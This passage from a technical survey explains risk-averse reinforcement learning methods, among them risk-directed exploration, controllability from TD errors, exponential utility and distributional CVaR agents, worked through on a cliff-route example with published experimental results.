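Law tested the method on two 20 by 20 grids, one with a cliff close to the agent's route and one with a cliff far from it. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, falling off a cliff gave −1, and all other moves gave 0. Each move had a 20 percent chance of slipping into a cell next to the intended one. Law set w = 0.5 and averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each.

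When the agent knew the true probabilities and rewards in advance, intermediate values of p worked best. Agents with these values scored higher than plain Boltzmann agents from the first episodes because they steered around the cliff. At p = 1 the agent ignored the goal unless it was within two moves. It wandered near the cliff for about 40,000 steps per episode, and about 70 percent of its episodes ended in a fall. Each step was fairly safe, but over so many steps a fall became likely. The wandering also gave the agent plenty of experience, and its learned values produced a relatively good policy when Law tested them.

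These results make the method look better than it is, because an agent that already knows all the probabilities and rewards could calculate the best policy without exploring. When the agent had to estimate them, which is a more realistic test, Sarsa needed about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score, and near the cliff its final policy could be worse than that of plain Boltzmann choice. Q-learning was affected less and still did better than plain Boltzmann choice. In the grid with the distant cliff, the method did better than plain Boltzmann choice whether or not the agent knew the probabilities.

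Law also compared the method at p = 0.6 with two exploration methods, one favouring states the agent had seldom visited and the other favouring actions it hadn't tried recently. Risk-directed choice scored higher than both, except when a Sarsa agent had to learn the probabilities near the cliff. It beat them easily when the cliff was distant, because favouring neglected places sends the agent to the cliff for no benefit.

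Law ran every value of p at the same nominal temperature of 0.05, so the agent with p = 0.6 was also exploring at an effective temperature of 0.125. Some of its advantage or disadvantage may have come from the extra randomness. A comparison with plain Boltzmann choice at 0.125 would have separated the effect of the randomness from the effect of adding risk.

Second, entropy can't have had much effect on the agent's choices. Every move slipped equally often, so away from the walls and the cliff all the actions in a state had the same entropy, which cancels in the Boltzmann formula. The agent must have relied mostly on the expected reward, which is negative when a fall is near and positive when the goal is. That term is also flawed, because Law divides it by the largest absolute expected reward available in the same state. If the worst action in a state has a 10 percent chance of a fall and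 the others have none, its normalized reward is −1, the same as for a step over the edge elsewhere. The agent can therefore use the measure to rank the actions within a state, but not to judge how dangerous the state is.

Law acknowledged that an agent that avoids risky states samples less of its environment and may learn a worse policy, but accepted this for the sake of survival. Law also acknowledged that an agent that never goes near a cliff will starve if the cliff lies between it and its food.

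Law compares this with an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, chose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave none or six with equal probability. At 19°C three seeds were enough to live on, and the birds preferred the reliable feeder. At 1°C three seeds no longer covered the energy the birds used, and they preferred the gamble. Law concludes that an agent's attitude to risk should depend on its circumstances, but kept p fixed throughout the experiments.

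### Temporal-difference errors as a warning

Law's measure requires estimated probabilities for every state and action, which is impractical when there are many states. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, avoid this by using a number the agent already computes. Every update of Q produces a temporal-difference error δ. If an action's errors stay large, its results are hard to predict, and Gehring and Precup call such an action less controllable. They define controllability as minus the average absolute error:

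C(s,a) = −E[|δ|]

The agent learns C alongside Q, with a step size α′ smaller than the one it uses for Q:

C(s,a) ← C(s,a) − α′(|δ| + C(s,a))

If C is −2, α′ is 0.1 and the latest error is 6, the update lowers C to −2.4. An error of exactly 2 would leave C unchanged. The agent then picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + ωC(s,a)

Since C is never positive, this is equivalent to Q − λ × risk, with ω as the safety weight and the average absolute error as the risk. Gehring and Precup preferred the average absolute error to the standard deviation because a few extreme errors affect it less. Their agent occasionally takes a random action and otherwise chooses greedily. Greedy choice depends only on which action has the highest score, so this rule does not have the temperature problem that Law's rule has.

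The measure gives sensible values for the three routes in the first section. Once the agent has learned that Short is worth 9, a successful trip produces an error of 1 and a fall produces an error of 19. Falls happen on 5 percent of trips, so the average error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9. The average is about 0.37 for Middle and 0 for Long. The agent prefers Middle to Short once ω is above about 0.45, and switches to Long when ω reaches about 12.

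But a controllable action can still be dangerous. Like entropy and variance, controllability measures only how predictable an outcome is, so the average error on Short would be 1.9 whether 5 or 95 percent of trips ended in a fall. If the robot always fell, controllability would reach 0, the best possible score, as soon as the agent had learned to expect the fall. Only Q would then keep the agent away from Short.

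Gehring and Precup first tested the method on an 18 by 18 grid with several slippery patches. Ordinary moves gave a reward of −1. Leaving a slippery cell gave a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1. An agent that maximizes expected return therefore has no reason to avoid the patches, and any detour lowers its expected return. Over 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each, Sarsa agents that used controllability learned faster than plain Sarsa agents, and their returns varied less. Intermediate values of ω gave the most stable results. Because the patches did no lasting damage, the experiment shows that the method can reduce noise but provides little evidence about accidents.

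The grid also shows a limitation of looking only one step ahead. The random reward arrives when the agent leaves a slippery cell, so every move out of the cell has about the same controllability, and C does not help the agent choose between them. A move into the patch has a fixed reward of −1, and its errors are large mainly because the estimated value of the slippery cell keeps changing while the agent learns. If the step size shrank and the estimates settled, these errors would shrink too, and most of the warning against entering the patch would disappear.

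In their second experiment, Gehring and Precup used a version of C that also includes part of the next action's C, so the C of earlier moves reflects later risk. The task offered two paths of equal length whose states mostly looked alike, but one path had a state that the agent could recognize. Controllability helped the agent settle on that path sooner. Very large values of ω slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

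In the hardest test, a simulated helicopter had to hover in random winds. Its state had 12 numbers, such as position and speed, and the agent chose among 256 combinations of controls. Gehring and Precup ran each setting 50 times. They tuned the learning rates for the agent without controllability, which should have favoured that agent. Even so, the agents with controllability learned much faster to stay in the air. With ω = 50 the early improvement was very large, but the agent remained too cautious and its final policy was worse than it could have been.

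They attribute the gain to the fact that staying in the air takes many good actions while crashing takes only one bad one, so a cautious agent survives longer and learns more from each episode. It can also postpone a doubtful action because it will probably encounter a similar situation later. They suggest lowering ω over time and say this would be necessary for the agent to reach the best policy in the limit, which is a more careful position than Law's. But they also say that controllability doesn't pollute the learned values, which is too strong a claim for agents trained with Sarsa, for the reason given earlier.

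Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, use the same signal with the opposite sign. They train a second policy to seek out large absolute errors, because such errors often mean that the agent still has something to learn. When the agent acts, it chooses between the actions suggested by this policy and those suggested by the ordinary one, whose objective stays the same.

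Whether an agent should seek or avoid large errors depends on their cause. Seeking errors that come from ignorance is a good way to learn, but seeking errors caused by randomness in the environment may waste the agent's time or put it in danger. The agent can't tell the two apart from the error alone, so if it avoids large errors, it will also avoid some harmless actions that it hasn't yet understood.

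### Recent methods of the same form

*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) describes the most direct descendant of both methods. Its agent learns with Sarsa and takes the action with the highest Q − λ × risk, where λ is the safety weight, except when it occasionally acts at random. In the paper's example, four actions have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and risks of 0.21, 0.37, 0.78 and 0.62. Plain Sarsa would favor the fourth action. With a safety weight of 0.5, the second action scores highest, at 0.115 against 0.09 for the fourth. This holds only for weights between 0.4 and 0.625. Above that range, the first action, which is the safest, scores highest.

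Their risk measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. In each state, they convert the current action values into shares that add up to 1, and do the same with the target values from the latest updates. They then compute the lowest-cost way to turn the first set of shares into the second. An action's risk is the difference between the share that flows out of it and the share that flows in, divided by the total transport cost.

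An action's outflow minus its inflow always equals its old share minus its new one, whichever transport plan is used. The total cost is the same for every action in the state, so it affects only how heavily risk is weighted there. The measure therefore amounts to how far an action's estimated value, relative to the others, is from its target, and is closely related to the temporal-difference error. This gap can arise because the agent hasn't finished learning as well as from randomness in the environment, although Shahrooei and Baheri describe the measure as capturing only the randomness.

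The results were good on a cliff grid with traps that pull the agent towards the edge. Averaged over 50 random seeds, these were the numbers of failures:

| Cliff grid | Sarsa | Q-learning | Shahrooei and Baheri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.7 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 196.9 | 77.6 | 30.1 |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | 523.6 | 362.7 | 196.5 |

The cautious agent also had the highest return on all three grids, so safety didn't reduce reward there. On a version of Gehring and Precup's slippery grid, the gains in return were small compared with the variation. In the 10 by 10 grid with high uncertainty, the cautious agent averaged −12.9, against −14.1 for Q-learning and −16.3 for Sarsa, with standard deviations between 17 and 20.

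The method helped much less with a simulated rover that couldn't see obstacles directly. Collisions fell by about 5 percent in the easiest version and 1 percent in a harder one, where the return also got worse. They didn't fall in the largest version. Shahrooei and Baheri explain that when the agent can't tell different situations apart, its values and targets become unreliable, and so does the risk computed from them.

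They also offer a proof that, with a large enough safety weight, the agent visits dangerous states less often in the long run than an ordinary agent. The proof assumes actions leading to danger acquire a high risk score. A predictable fall breaks this assumption, because once the agent has learned to expect the fall, its estimate matches the target.

Some newer methods add the penalty to a policy after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) does this with a neural network that uses the history of what it has done to adapt to new tasks, without changing its parameters. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action. The safety weight λ is zero during training. When the agent is in use, the paper's method, A-Lag, multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), and raises or lowers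 λ after each episode depending on whether the agent exceeded its cost budget.

This is the repaired form of Law's rule, with the trained policy in place of the Boltzmann weights, and it avoids the fault in the original. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising λ never increases the expected predicted cost. As λ rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across actions. The penalty therefore works fastest where the policy splits its probability between actions with low and high predicted costs, and it changes nothing if every likely action has the same predicted cost.

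Kwon and colleagues tested A-Lag in five simulated environments, including mazes with hidden hazards and running robots with a hidden speed limit. Compared with the same kind of network without the penalty, A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments and a lower final return in four. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they also ran A-Lag with λ held at zero. Turning the penalty on made the agent exceed its budget less often in every environment and lowered the average cost in four.

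The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant. The share of episodes over budget fell from 21 to 18 percent, but the average cost rose, and the average excess over budget per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the predicted cost of the next action. An action with a low predicted cost can lead to a state where every option has a high cost. Law's one-step risk has the same weakness.

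Researchers have tried similar rules on language models, where the "action" is a piece of text. A simple version generates many candidate responses and scores each by its reward minus a fixed multiple of its predicted cost. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) includes this method as a baseline, with a weight of 5 on the cost. Generating more candidates hardly helped: the share of safe responses was 48 percent with 100 candidates, 54 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 500. A variant that builds the text in stages and keeps the best partial responses reached 50 to 52 percent in some settings and 87 percent in others. The same weight can give very different levels of safety, and a high enough reward can always outweigh the penalty.

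One way to avoid this is to remove the most dangerous actions before comparing the rest. The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) discards every action whose predicted risk is above a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the highest risk-adjusted value. If every action is above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, regardless of value.

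## Learning action values that already include caution

A designer can build caution into the learning update instead of the choice of action. The values of earlier actions then also reflect later risks, and the agent can choose the action with the highest learned value without a separate risk term. Researchers have proposed several such updates, which differ mainly in how much more weight they give to bad results than to good ones.

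### Worst-case learning

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the most cautious of them, Q̂-learning, which looks for the policy with the best worst case. Heger wrote it for costs. For rewards, the update is

Q̂(s,a) ← min[Q̂(s,a), r + γ max_b Q̂(s′,b)]

The agent starts with values that are too high and lowers a value whenever a result is worse than the stored value. Good results never raise a value, so the rule needs no step size. If the agent keeps trying every action until it has seen every possible outcome, the values converge to the highest return it can guarantee even if every random outcome is the worst possible.

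For the three routes, those values are −10, −10 and 4, so the agent settles on Long, but only after falling on the other two. A greedy agent takes Short until it falls, after 20 trips on average, then takes Middle until it falls there too, after about 100 more. A single faulty reading can also rule out a good action permanently.

In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a cliff grid with unreliable moves. As Law reports, the agent learned to jump off the cliff from the start square. To see why, suppose that each move carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode, and any move near the edge might slip over it. In the worst case, the agent falls whatever it does, so jumping at once, for a total penalty of 100, is better than walking five steps first, for a total of 105.

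When Gaskett's agent chose its actions ε-greedily, it instead learned a risky path very close to the edge. This may be because the update takes the maximum over next actions, as if the agent would always choose the highest-valued one. The worst case therefore includes slips caused by the environment but not the agent's own random moves.

Gaskett's softened version mixes the best and worst next actions:

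Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ((1 − ζ) max_b Q(s′,b) + ζ min_b Q(s′,b)) − Q(s,a)]

At ζ = 0, Gaskett's rule is ordinary Q-learning. Its minimum is over what the agent might do next, whereas the minimum in Heger's worst-case algorithm is over what the environment might do. The two therefore differ even at ζ = 1, which Law describes as the worst-case algorithm. The three routes have no next action, so Gaskett's rule converges to 9, 8.315 and 4 for every ζ, and the agent takes Short.

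The rule can be very pessimistic where there are next actions. In the cliff-edge cell from the first section, the best move is worth −10 and the step over the edge −113. At ζ = 0.5 the rule passes back −61.5, even if the agent would never step over the edge. This fits Gaskett's result at ζ = 0.5, where the agent was about as pessimistic as with Q̂-learning, although it sometimes reached the goal.

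In *Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning*, a 1995 conference paper later put online, Karakoulas (2013) calls Heger's criterion the most risk-averse strategy and offers a milder one. The update replaces both the immediate reward and the value of the next state with φ × mean − (1 − φ) × variance. This ranks actions the same way as mean − λ × variance with λ = (1 − φ)/φ. At φ = 0.5, the setting in Karakoulas's experiment, the three routes would rank in the order Middle, Long, Short. But mean minus variance can fall when one outcome improves, as Majumdar and Pavone's two controllers showed, and this update would carry that error back to the values of earlier actions.

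### Giving bad surprises more weight

In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed leaving the rewards alone and changing how far each temporal-difference error moves the estimate. With δ = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a), the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(1 − κ)δ when δ is positive, and

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(1 + κ)δ when it is not.

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. Positive values make the agent cautious, negative values make it seek risk, and κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The method judges an outcome by the sign of the error, not the sign of the reward, so a reward of 50 counts as bad if the agent expected 100.

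Suppose Short has its ordinary value of 9, the step size is 0.1, and κ = 0.5. A successful trip has an error of 1 and raises the estimate by 0.05. A fall has an error of −19 and lowers the estimate by 2.85, compared with 1.9 in ordinary Q-learning. Falls now outweigh successes, so the estimate drifts down until the weighted errors balance at about 7.3.

Multiplying the odds of a result below the stored value by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) gives the same number. At κ = 0.5 this factor is 3, which raises the chance of a fall on Short from 5 to about 14 percent. Middle is worth about 8.0 at this κ, so the agent prefers it. The agent takes Short when κ is below about 0.32 and Long when κ is above about 0.94. As κ approaches 1, the values approach Heger's worst case.

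Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalize this rule by passing the error through a utility function u:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[u(δ) − x₀]

Here x₀ is a reference level, usually 0. A concave u, which flattens out for large gains, makes the agent cautious. Shen and colleagues prove that the values converge with probability 1 to the unique solution of E[u(δ)] = x₀ for every state and action. Their proof requires finitely many states and actions, a discount rate below 1, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The function u must also be strictly increasing, equal x₀ at some point, and have a slope that stays between two positive constants.

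Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule meets the condition on u because its slopes are 1 − κ and 1 + κ. But strong caution slows learning. In the proof by Shen and colleagues, each full round of averaged updates shrinks the remaining error by at least a fraction (1 − γ)(1 − κ)/(1 + κ) at the largest step size the proof allows. With γ = 0.9, that fraction is 10 percent at κ = 0 and about 0.5 percent at κ = 0.9.

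Shen and colleagues developed the method partly to model people. They had 30 volunteers play an investment game for 80 rounds of three decisions each. The method fitted the volunteers' choices much better than ordinary Q-learning or a version that applied u only to the rewards. Most of the fitted functions were risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones. A designer shouldn't copy that pattern into a robot, because the robot would then underweight large losses.

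### Exponential utility

Caution at every step can add up to more than the designer intended. For example, an episode might have ten steps, each with a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and no discounting. At κ = 0.5, Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule gives each step a value of −0.5 and the whole sequence a value of −5. If the designer applied the same weighting once, to the total, the value would be only about −1.4, because positive and negative rewards partly cancel.

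Exponential utility gives the same answer both ways. The agent treats a return R as having utility −exp(βR), where β is negative for a cautious agent. The value of a gamble is the certain return m that has the same expected utility, so exp(βm) = E[exp(βR)], and therefore

m = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

At β = −0.5, each of the ten steps is worth about −0.24. Their sum and the value of the total are both −2.4. The calculation uses the entropic risk measure from the earlier section, with the sign of β reversed.

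When β is close to 0, the criterion is approximately the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(βR)] ≈ 1 + βE[R] + (β²/2)E[R²]

Taking the logarithm, keeping terms up to β² and dividing by β leaves

m ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R]

With negative β, this is a variance penalty with a safety weight of λ = −β/2. (Shen and colleagues print the expansion without the factor of ½.)

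The approximation breaks down when a rare loss is large compared with 1/|β|, and rare large losses are the main reason to use the criterion. These are the values for the three routes:

| What the stored value converges to | Short | Middle | Long | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 9 | 8.3 | 4 | Short |
| Heger's worst case | −10 | −10 | 4 | Long |
| Reweighted errors, κ = 0.5 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 4 | Middle |
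| Reweighted errors, κ = 0.95 | −3.4 | 3.3 | 4 | Long |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 4 | Middle |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.5 | −4.0 | −0.8 | 4 | Long |
| Mean and variance approximation, β = −0.5 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 4 | Middle |

For Short at β = −0.1, the calculation is 0.95 × exp(−1) + 0.05 × exp(1) = 0.485. The logarithm of this is −0.723, and dividing by −0.1 gives 7.2. At β = −0.5, the two terms are 0.0064 for the successes and 7.42 for the falls, so the falls determine almost the whole value. The variance approximation does not capture this effect. It overestimates Short's value by more than 8 points and selects Middle instead of Long.

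To learn these values step by step, write the return as the next reward plus the rest, R = r + R′. Then exp(βR) = exp(βr) × exp(βR′), so the quantity W(s,a) = E[exp(βR)] under the best later actions satisfies

W(s,a) = E[exp(βr) × min_b W(s′,b)]

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation. It multiplies terms where the ordinary equation adds them, and it takes a minimum because a smaller W means a higher value when β is negative. In terms of values, it becomes

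Q_β(s,a) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + max_b Q_β(s′,b)))]

This simple form does not hold with discounting. A return that starts t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, which has the same effect on choices as replacing β with βγᵗ. With γ = 0.9 and β = −0.5, an agent planning from the start would take Long if it met the three routes immediately, but Short if it met them 22 steps later. A designer can either accept a plan that grows less cautious with time or reapply the criterion at every step, but the second option does not measure the risk of the total discounted return.

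The exponentials also cause numerical trouble. Gosavi, Das and Murray warn in *Beyond Exponential Utility Functions* that exponentials can overflow when rewards vary widely, which is when caution matters most. At β = −0.5, a return of −1,500 requires exp(750), which is too large for a standard double-precision number. Storing Q_β instead of W keeps the stored values themselves manageable.

Gosavi and colleagues drop the exponential and maximize the average reward minus λ times its variance. Their update penalizes each reward by its squared distance from the long-run average and multiplies the next state's value by a number just below 1, which lets them prove that the estimates stay bounded. This is sensible for problems like maintenance scheduling, where a manager dislikes variable income. For rare disasters, dropping the exponential sacrifices too much, as the last row of the table shows.

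### Exponential utility without a model

Older methods for exponential utility without discounting needed the transition probabilities. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, learn the values from samples alone. With negative β for caution, their update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(1 − exp(βδ))

This has the same form as Shen and colleagues' rule, with u(δ) = 1 − exp(βδ). At β = −0.1 and a stored value of 9 for Short, a success contributes 0.095 and a fall contributes −5.7. The fall's error is 19 times as large as the success's, but it moves the estimate about 60 times as far.

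Shen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because the slope of the exponential has no upper limit and there is no discounting to shrink errors. Su and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 for tasks that always end eventually, provided that the errors stay within set bounds. The bounds are necessary because the true value may be minus infinity. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the task ends with probability 0.1 after each step. The expected return is −10, but the exponential value is minus infinity once β is below about −0.105, because as the task runs longer, the penalty grows faster than the probability shrinks. If an error leaves the bounds, the algorithm records the value as minus infinity.

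They also use the method to optimize entropic value at risk (EVaR), which is coherent and always finite in these tasks. At level ρ, and with β negative as before, it is the largest value over all β of

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] − (1/β) log ρ

The algorithm learns a separate table for each of many values of β and keeps the best result. EVaR is stricter than CVaR at the same level. At the 10% level, the three routes have EVaR scores of about −7.7, −3.4 and 4, so the agent would take Long, whereas it would take Middle under CVaR.

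Su and colleagues tested the method on a cliff grid where moves went astray 9% of the time. At the 20% level, the learned values came close to the exact solution after about 20,000 samples, and six random seeds gave similar results. Their comparison of two levels is less convincing. Over 48,000 simulated episodes, the policy for the 20% level had an average return of 1.92, and all its returns were above 0. The policy for the less cautious 60% level averaged −0.074. At any level, the first policy's EVaR is above 0 because all its returns are, while the second's is below 0 because EVaR can't exceed the mean. The second policy therefore can't be optimal at the 60% level. Either the learning had not converged or the reported figures are wrong.

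*Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (Jia, 2026) shows that when time is continuous and the randomness comes in small, steady disturbances, ordinary learning can replace the exponentials with one extra term, β/2 times the accumulated squared changes in the agent's value along its path. The update by Su and colleagues has a similar form when errors are small, because 1 − exp(βδ) is then roughly proportional to δ + (β/2)δ². A large temporal-difference error therefore lowers the value, much as it lowers the score in Gehring and Precup's method, but here later updates carry the penalty back to earlier actions.

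Jia also points out that exponential utility protects against errors in the agent's model. The criterion equals the minimum, over alternative models, of the expected return plus a term that grows as the model departs from the original. For Short, the minimizing model has a 28 percent chance of a fall at β = −0.1 and a 99.9 percent chance at β = −0.5. In simulated control tasks with limited data, Jia found that a risk-sensitive agent estimated the optimal policy more accurately than an ordinary one, and that the best amount of risk sensitivity shrank as the data grew. Some caution can therefore help even a designer who cares only about average return.

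Other researchers build coherent risk measures into the update. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* (Köse and Ruszczyński, 2020) proves that risk-averse versions of temporal-difference learning converge with probability 1, and tests them on a transportation problem. *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczynski and Zhang, 2026) combines Q-learning with coherent risk measures based on small batches of samples. It gives an upper bound on how much reward the agent loses while learning, but the bound contains the batch size raised to the power of the number of steps. With a batch size of two and 20 steps, that factor is about a million.

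### Whether to keep value and risk separate

Law, and Gehring and Precup, prefer to keep risk out of the learned values to preserve the true long-term value. When risk is included, a stored value of 7.2 for Short at β = −0.1 could equally describe a route that always returns 7.2, so the designer can't tell from it how often the robot falls or how much the caution reduces the return. Changing β also means learning a new table.

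This is fairly easy to remedy, at least when the values fit in a table. Su and colleagues update the tables for all their values of β from the same samples, and a designer can add an ordinary Q-learning table in the same way. But that table gives the return of the best ordinary policy. To find the expected return of the cautious policy, the agent needs another estimate based on the actions that policy chooses.

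The worry about excessive pessimism applies to Gaskett's cliff-jumping agent, but milder settings don't necessarily make an agent too pessimistic. At κ = 0.5 or β = −0.1, the robot takes Middle instead of Short, which lowers its expected return by 0.685 and cuts its chance of a fall from 5 percent to 1 percent.

One argument for combining the two is that a separate one-step risk can miss danger further ahead. Suppose the robot first chooses between two doors, with only Short behind the left door and only Middle behind the right. Going through either door is safe, so both have a one-step risk of 0. The score Q − λ × risk is then 9 for the left door and 8.315 for the right, and the robot goes left however large λ is. The risk term includes the drop only once the robot is through the left door, where Short is the only route. With exponential utility at β = −0.1, the left door is worth 7.2 and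 the right 8.0, so the robot goes right. Law's two-step measure would also help here, but not if a long enough corridor followed each door.

This is a reason to look more than a step or two ahead, but risk can still be kept separate. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk, the probability of ever reaching an error state, is propagated back from later states through its own table. It would be 0.05 for the left door and 0.01 for the right, and the robot would go right once λ exceeded about 17. The designer must make sure that both tables are computed for the same later behaviour. If Q is computed for the boldest later choices and the risk table for careful ones, their combination describes a policy the agent will never follow.

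A separate risk table is also the only one of these options that works when the rewards leave out the harm. Heger's rule, reweighted errors and exponential utility all use only the rewards, so in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank they would give the constant outflow of 0.8 a perfect value, however often the tank level passed its limit.

A single cautious value is simpler and accounts for distant danger, provided the rewards record the harm and the designer has settled on a degree of caution. Keeping two long-range estimates is better if the designer wants to adjust the caution later or report the expected return. An agent that learns the whole distribution of returns can compute both from that one estimate.

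## Reading risk from a learned distribution of returns

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates how likely each possible return from an action is, rather than only the average return. It can then use this distribution to compute the mean, VaR, CVaR or any other measure of the return.

### From returns to quantiles

Let Z(s,a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Its mean is the action value Q(s,a). The distribution satisfies its own Bellman equation:

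Z(s,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(S′,A′)

R, S′ and A′ are the random reward, next state and next action, and =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose a corridor gives a reward of −1 and leads to Short, with no discounting. Short returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, so the corridor returns 9 with probability 0.95 and −11 with probability 0.05. If an action can lead to several states, the agent mixes their distributions in proportion to how likely each state is.

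Storing every possible return is impractical in a large problem, so many methods store a fixed number of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the VaR at the 10% level. To learn it, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1 of a step when a new sample of the return is higher and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when the sample is lower, so the estimate settles where nine samples in ten are higher. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule also gives more weight to samples below the estimate, but it scales each correction by the size of the error, while the quantile rule uses only the error's sign.

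With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the mean is the average of all 100 and the CVaR at the 10% level is the average of the lowest ten. For Middle, one quantile is −10 and the other 99 are 8.5, which gives the correct mean (8.315) and CVaR (6.65). With only 20 quantiles, the lowest one represents the 2.5% level. Because falls happen on 1% of trips, all 20 quantiles equal 8.5 and the estimate leaves out the falls.

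Such errors can build up as the agent passes quantiles back from state to state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that over H undiscounted steps, the error in CVaR at level ρ is at most HΔ/(2Nρ), where Δ is the range of possible returns and N is the number of quantiles. They tested this on a chain of 70 steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. With 1,000 quantiles and a level of 10%, the bound is 24.5, a weak guarantee for returns between 0 and 70. The actual error was smaller by a constant factor, but it grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound does.

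That result assumes a fixed policy. If the agent is also choosing its actions, its estimated return distribution may never converge, even if the estimated means do. Law's two lotteries both have a mean of 100, so an agent that compares only means could keep switching between them, and the CVaR it computes for earlier actions would keep changing.

### Sampling only the bad outcomes

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network that takes a state and a fraction between 0 and 1, and outputs the quantile of each action's return at that fraction. Averaging the outputs over fractions drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 estimates the action's mean return, while drawing them uniformly from 0 to 0.1 estimates its CVaR at the 10% level. The agent takes the action with the highest average, so drawing only low fractions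 makes it cautious, and other ways of drawing them give other attitudes to risk.

Dabney and colleagues tested this on six Atari games. Two cautious versions of the agent scored higher than the ordinary version on Asterix and Assault, but the more cautious of the two, which used CVaR at the 10% level, scored lower on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did much worse than the ordinary one on three of the six games. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may help the agent stay alive longer, which in many games leads to more points. But they reported average scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent's worst playthroughs improved. They also left open whether the method converges to the best policy by the chosen risk measure.

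*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same technique to a learned distribution of costs. It draws only the upper fractions because high costs are the bad outcomes.

### A utility built from the mean and the tail

CVaR at the 10% level ignores the better nine tenths of outcomes. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combine it, or VaR, with the mean:

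U(s,a) = αE[Z(s,a)] + (1 − α)Risk[Z(s,a)]

Here α sets the balance between the mean return and the risk term, and is not a step size. Risk is the VaR or CVaR of the return, so higher values are safer. At α = 1 the agent considers only the mean, and at α = 0 it considers only the bad outcomes. With CVaR, this is the coherent combination described earlier, with a safety weight of λ = 1 − α.

The agent uses U instead of Q to choose actions in the environment, apart from occasional random ones, and to decide which next action the learning update assumes. The update then passes back that next action's return distribution unaltered. The learned distribution therefore describes the returns of the cautious policy, and the designer can still read off that policy's expected return. This avoids a mismatch that separate tables can create, in which the values assume a bolder policy than the risk estimates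 do.

With CVaR at the 10% level and α = 0.5, the three routes score as follows:

- Short: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5
- Middle: 0.5 × 8.315 + 0.5 × 6.65 = 7.48
- Long: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

The agent takes Middle, and would switch to Short only if α were above about 0.91. It also handles the two doors from the previous section correctly, because the distribution behind each door passes back to the door. The left door scores 4.5 and the right door 7.48.

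The choice of risk measure can change which route the agent takes. Théate and Ernst used VaR at the 10% level in their experiments. In this example, that measure doesn't capture the falls on Short, so Short scores 9.5 against 8.41 for Middle and the agent takes the most dangerous route. Their formula for CVaR averages all returns at or below the VaR, so it also understates the danger of Short. The formula doesn't cause this problem when returns vary continuously, as they do in their experiments.

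The experiments tested the method on three 3 × 3 grids, with α = 0.5. In "risky rewards", the agent chooses between two equally distant goals. One gives a reward of about 0.3, while the other gives about 1 with probability 0.75 and about −1 otherwise. In "risky transitions", the agent must move against a wind that blows half the time to reach the nearer goal. In "risky grid world", the shortest path crosses a trap that gives a reward of about −2 with probability 0.25, and a longer path avoids it. The baseline was DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network.

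| Grid | Mean return, DQN | Mean return, U | VaR at 10%, DQN | VaR at 10%, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.246 | −0.126 |
| Risky transitions | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.118 | 0.346 |
| Risky grid world | 0.347 | 0.333 | −1.03 | 0.018 |

The agent avoided the trap in risky grid world while barely reducing its average return, but it gave up two thirds of its average return in risky rewards. Théate and Ernst report that their algorithm performs about the same as DQN when α = 1, so the differences probably come from U and not from learning a distribution.

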